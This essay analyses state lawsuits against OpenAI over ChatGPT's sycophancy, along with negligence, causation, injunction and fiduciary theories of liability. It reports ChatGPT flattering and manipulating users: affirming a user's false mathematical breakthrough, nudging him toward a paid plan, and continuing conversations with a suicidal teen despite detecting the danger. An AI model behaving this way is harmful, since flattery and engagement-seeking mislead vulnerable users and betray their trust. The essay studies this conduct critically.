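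OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide long before using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. The repeated urging helps OpenAI argue that ChatGPT didn't cause his death, but it may also help show that OpenAI knew of the danger, because it suggests that the software repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

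On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts against the company and Altman, including deception, negligence, defective design and fraud. It alleges that ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it and suggests new topics to prolong conversations, because long conversations produce training data and sell subscriptions. In one example, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. It allegedly told him he would need a paid plan to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages.

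The Brooks case fits Florida's theory well, but one sale doesn't prove that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people into paying. The known facts about HH, the flattering update of April 2025, support the narrower claim that OpenAI chose the version that brought the most people back and released it despite its testers' unease. The complaint also cites the OpenAI and MIT trial to support its addiction claims, but that trial can't show that heavy use made people lonelier. Much of the rest of the complaint relies on news reports, and Florida would need OpenAI's internal records to prove it.

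A coalition of 42 states is seeking records from OpenAI. According to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*, New York's attorney general issued a subpoena for documents on subjects including advertising, engagement and retention, minors, and the policies that govern OpenAI's models. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) listed ChatGPT's agreeable tone among the features under scrutiny and said "sycophancy" could become the year's defining word in AI regulation. OpenAI says it is cooperating.

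A subpoena demands evidence without accusing the recipient of wrongdoing. The evidence from this one could answer questions that Georgetown Law raised in 2025, such as who approved the April update, what reports staff had already written about flattery, and what score would have stopped the launch.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

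OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), credited to Platformer. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reported that OpenAI pointed to its protections for children. This is a reasonable answer to the claims about minors, but it doesn't address the claim that flattery served to increase engagement among adults.

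None of these allegations has been proven in court. In September 2026, a federal judge returned Florida's suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling decided only which court would hear the case.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

Under Florida's consumer law, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer to their detriment. The state doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide or delusion. To collect a penalty, it must show that OpenAI knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

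Internal findings are the best evidence of that knowledge, but outside warnings are evidence too. In December 2025, state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter citing numerous incidents of harm, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). A company that received the letter can't easily argue later that it hadn't been warned of the danger.

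The penalty for deception depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Florida can seek up to $10,000 per willful violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if a judge counted each of 20 misleading advertisements as a violation, but $20 billion if the judge counted each of two million users. Neither side can be sure of the maximum when negotiating a settlement before trial.

Deception law can also expose a company to liability for breaking a voluntary promise. The eight states cite an unfulfilled pledge of more computing power for safety research as part of a false appearance of safety. Florida alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to one safety team and delivered 1 or 2%. A plaintiff could make the same argument about the May 2025 promise to block launches if OpenAI had publicized it and then ignored it.

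But that promise would be hard to enforce because OpenAI never said how strong a warning had to be. Courts also tend to dismiss vague statements like OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" as puffery, meaning boasts no reasonable customer relies on. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises. The rule against misleading omissions partly corrects this, since a company can deceive people by staying silent about a danger it knows of.

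A deception case may also leave the product unchanged. Among other things, Florida wants the court to forbid OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. OpenAI could satisfy that part of an order by adding a warning, without making the model less flattering.

### Negligence and defective design

Negligence law looks at what the company did. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an injury, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

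*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that testing an update for another week would cost a company $5 million, and that releasing it without that testing would lead to one death per 100 million users before anyone noticed. A company with 500 million users should expect five deaths. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the expected loss would be $50 million, and skipping the extra week would be negligent. A start-up with 50,000 users would have an expected loss of only $5,000, so it would not have to accept the same delay.

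A finding of harm changes the probability of harm, *P*, that a careful company would use. Managers may reasonably think the risk is tiny until a tester objects, but then they have to investigate or explain why the tester was wrong. Avoiding research is not a complete defense, because the legal test is what a careful company would have foreseen.

Florida's negligence claim is mostly about how quickly OpenAI released the original GPT-4o in 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week so that it could launch a day before Google's rival model, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If Florida can prove this, the burden of further testing in Hand's formula would be launching after Google, and OpenAI would find it hard to justify avoiding that burden if the danger was foreseeable.

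A claim of defective design doesn't require proof of carelessness. Florida argues that ordinary users wouldn't expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, and that OpenAI could have built a safer one. In OpenAI's tests, its October 2025 update to GPT-5 greatly improved the model's answers in difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, which could support the second argument. US courts often don't allow evidence of later repairs to prove fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but may allow it to show that a safer design was feasible. In California, where the Raines sued, this rule doesn't cover claims of strict liability for a defective product.

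OpenAI's defenses are clearest in suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also raised a constitutional free speech defense, which one victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

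Another federal judge in Florida considered similar defenses in May 2025, in the suit against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old. She let the product claims proceed only so far as they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling established no facts about the death, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

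Her distinction between design and ideas favors claims about engagement. A fact that ChatGPT gives a gunman looks a lot like speech. OpenAI's decision to pick the version with the best return rate looks much more like a design choice, because it affects the tone of every conversation, whatever its subject.

### Proving what caused an injury

Cause is the hardest thing for an injured user to prove. In an earlier example, an update raised the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.084%. Among 800 million weekly users, 672,000 people would show signs, and the update would account for 112,000 of them. The probability that it accounts for any particular person's signs is

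(0.084 − 0.07) / 0.084 = 1/6

A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. On these statistics alone, all 672,000 people would lose, although the company had harmed 112,000 of them. Statistics alone could meet that standard only if the update more than doubled the rate, to above 0.14%.

Plaintiffs can add evidence about their own case, and chat logs are unusually good evidence because they record what the chatbot said and when. The suits therefore mostly involve people whose conversations were extreme. Someone whom an update made slightly lonelier has almost no chance in court, so companies face large damages for the worst replies and almost none for small effects spread over many people.

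Damages also come late. HH was available for only a few days, but a lawsuit over it could take years, and the managers who approved it might have left by then. Damages can still influence later launches if managers expect to pay them, but they don't require anyone to run a particular test.

### Court orders and the next launch

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can directly affect a launch. On September 28, 2026, Florida asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general argued that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology. The eight other states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT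 operates, and some of their demands would restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

These requests are broad, and a court order usually has to be precise enough for a company to know what it forbids. Few judges would want to decide whether an AI model shares human values. They could much more easily require OpenAI to get an outside test for sycophancy before it changes ChatGPT's default model, and to stop the release if the model fails to meet a set score.

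The parties could also agree on such terms, as Meta and the states did when they settled. OpenAI has a reason to negotiate, because nine state courts could each order something different. The investigation also burdens OpenAI before any court rules, because a company preparing to sell shares has to disclose an investigation of this size to investors, as eWeek noted.

### Information fiduciaries and their critics

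In 2016, Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating online companies that collect sensitive data as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, doctor or lawyer, who must act in another person's interests. Balkin reasoned that people reveal a great deal to online companies, can't see what the companies do with it, and trust the companies partly because they invite it. Patients are in a similar position with doctors, who may not use what patients reveal to harm them.

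Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known reply in 2019. They pointed out that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. If stockholders gain when people spend more time on the site and users gain when they spend less, directors can't be loyal to both. A duty weak enough to fit the company's current business would change little, and a stronger one would require the company to change how it makes money. Khan and Pozen also worried that the idea would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

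Balkin resolved the formal conflict by noting that directors may not break the law to increase profits, so a legal duty to users would come first. The directors of a chemical company, for example, can't justify illegal dumping by saying that stockholders wanted it. But the practical conflict remains, because managers under pressure to grow would probably read a vague duty as narrowly as they could. The problem is somewhat milder at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance users' interests against stockholders', though this is a weaker duty than putting users first.

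### Why a conflict can be a breach without harm

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, defends a narrower version of the idea, which covers AI assistants that people use over long periods, not every online platform. Lange, a philosopher, begins with three features of the relationship between developer and user. The developer controls things that matter to the user's welfare, the user can't check how it exercises that control, and the user comes to rely on it.

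Those features aren't enough by themselves, since employers also have power over workers without being their fiduciaries. Lange thinks the deciding factor is whether the developer undertakes to act for the user. It does so, even without a contract, when it designs an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user and so invites their trust. He argues that a general assistant meets the standard if someone uses it for months, customizes it and tells it about their life.

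He then distinguishes three kinds of measure. Feedback that tracks whether users benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. Relying on them becomes disloyal if the developer knows that they mislead and doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict directly by giving the developer its own interest in how the assistant treats the user.

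In Lange's view, a developer breaches its duty by making decisions under that conflict, whether or not anyone is hurt. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a business she personally profits from. She has broken her duty even if the investment does well. The beneficiary can't see her reasons and shouldn't have to wait for a loss to find out whether they were good.

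Lange requires developers to eliminate a conflict if they can. Otherwise they must neutralize it, so that it doesn't affect their judgment, and if they can't do that either, they must stop the conflicted activity. To neutralize the conflict over engagement, he proposes:

- separate teams for engagement targets and for design choices that affect users;
- independent review of training and testing, with a written justification whenever the developer puts engagement ahead of users' interests;
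- records of the basis for each decision, which outsiders or regulators can examine later;
- identifiable people who are responsible for those decisions.

HH is a simpler case under this standard than in a negligence suit. Thumbs-up ratings measured satisfaction, and in April 2025 OpenAI may not have understood how misleading they could be. But it also used return rates to compare versions of the model. A reviewer would need to show only that OpenAI's interest in growth had influenced which model people got, not that HH had harmed anyone.

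This makes the duty easier to apply but also very broad. A company that excluded return rates from every decision could release a less useful model. OpenAI could instead have a team with no growth target choose the model, using both return rates and evidence of harm. This would neutralize the conflict better than a written justification from the product team, which could always write that people returned because they liked the answers.

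Lange also derives a duty to know, under which a developer that could detect a gradual harm and doesn't look has failed in its duty of care, even if its decisions turn out well. If the developer says that monitoring would cost too much, he thinks people with no commercial tie to it should be able to examine its data and cost estimates and publish what they find. He also doesn't think a warning at sign-up is enough for sycophancy, because users forget it or assume that the current conversation is an exception. His view would rule out relying on such a warning, which is the cheapest way to comply with an order against deception.

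One part of Lange's account could make it harder to act on evidence. He imagines a developer that expects engagement to fall if its assistant pushes back more, but makes the change anyway because it thinks users will be better off. The developer is loyal, but Lange says it can still breach a duty of good faith by imposing its own view of what is good for people who had chosen the earlier version. Some users who lost access to GPT-4o in August 2025 would agree.

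In Lange's example, however, there is no sign of harm. When monitoring has found a harmful pattern, Lange's duty of care requires the developer to respond, and he permits changes that protect minors or comply with the law. The difficult cases are those in between, where the evidence is suggestive but weak. For these, Lange would ask developers for a stronger justification and, where possible, to let the user choose.

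### What a disloyal company would owe

Lange writes about how companies should organize themselves and doesn't address what users could win in court. Legislators would probably have to give users a clear right to sue. US senators proposed the Data Care Act of 2018, which would have imposed a duty of loyalty on online companies and had federal and state officials enforce it, but Congress didn't pass it.

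Traditional trust law suggests a possible remedy. In *Boardman v Phipps*, a 1966 British case, a trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries used information gained while acting for the trust to buy shares for themselves. The trust also made money, and the court accepted that the two had acted honestly, but it still made them give up their profit, less an allowance for their work.

Applied to chatbots, this rule would take away profits from conflicts of interest even where damages would not. Suppose an update that makes a chatbot more flattering earns a company an extra $50 million, and injured users can prove losses of $10 million. After paying damages, the company is still $40 million ahead. If it had to surrender the profit instead, it would gain nothing from the update, even if no user could prove an injury.

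A court would have to estimate how much the update had earned, which is usually difficult. An AI company may already have much of the necessary data, because the A/B test it used to choose the update also measured how many more people came back.
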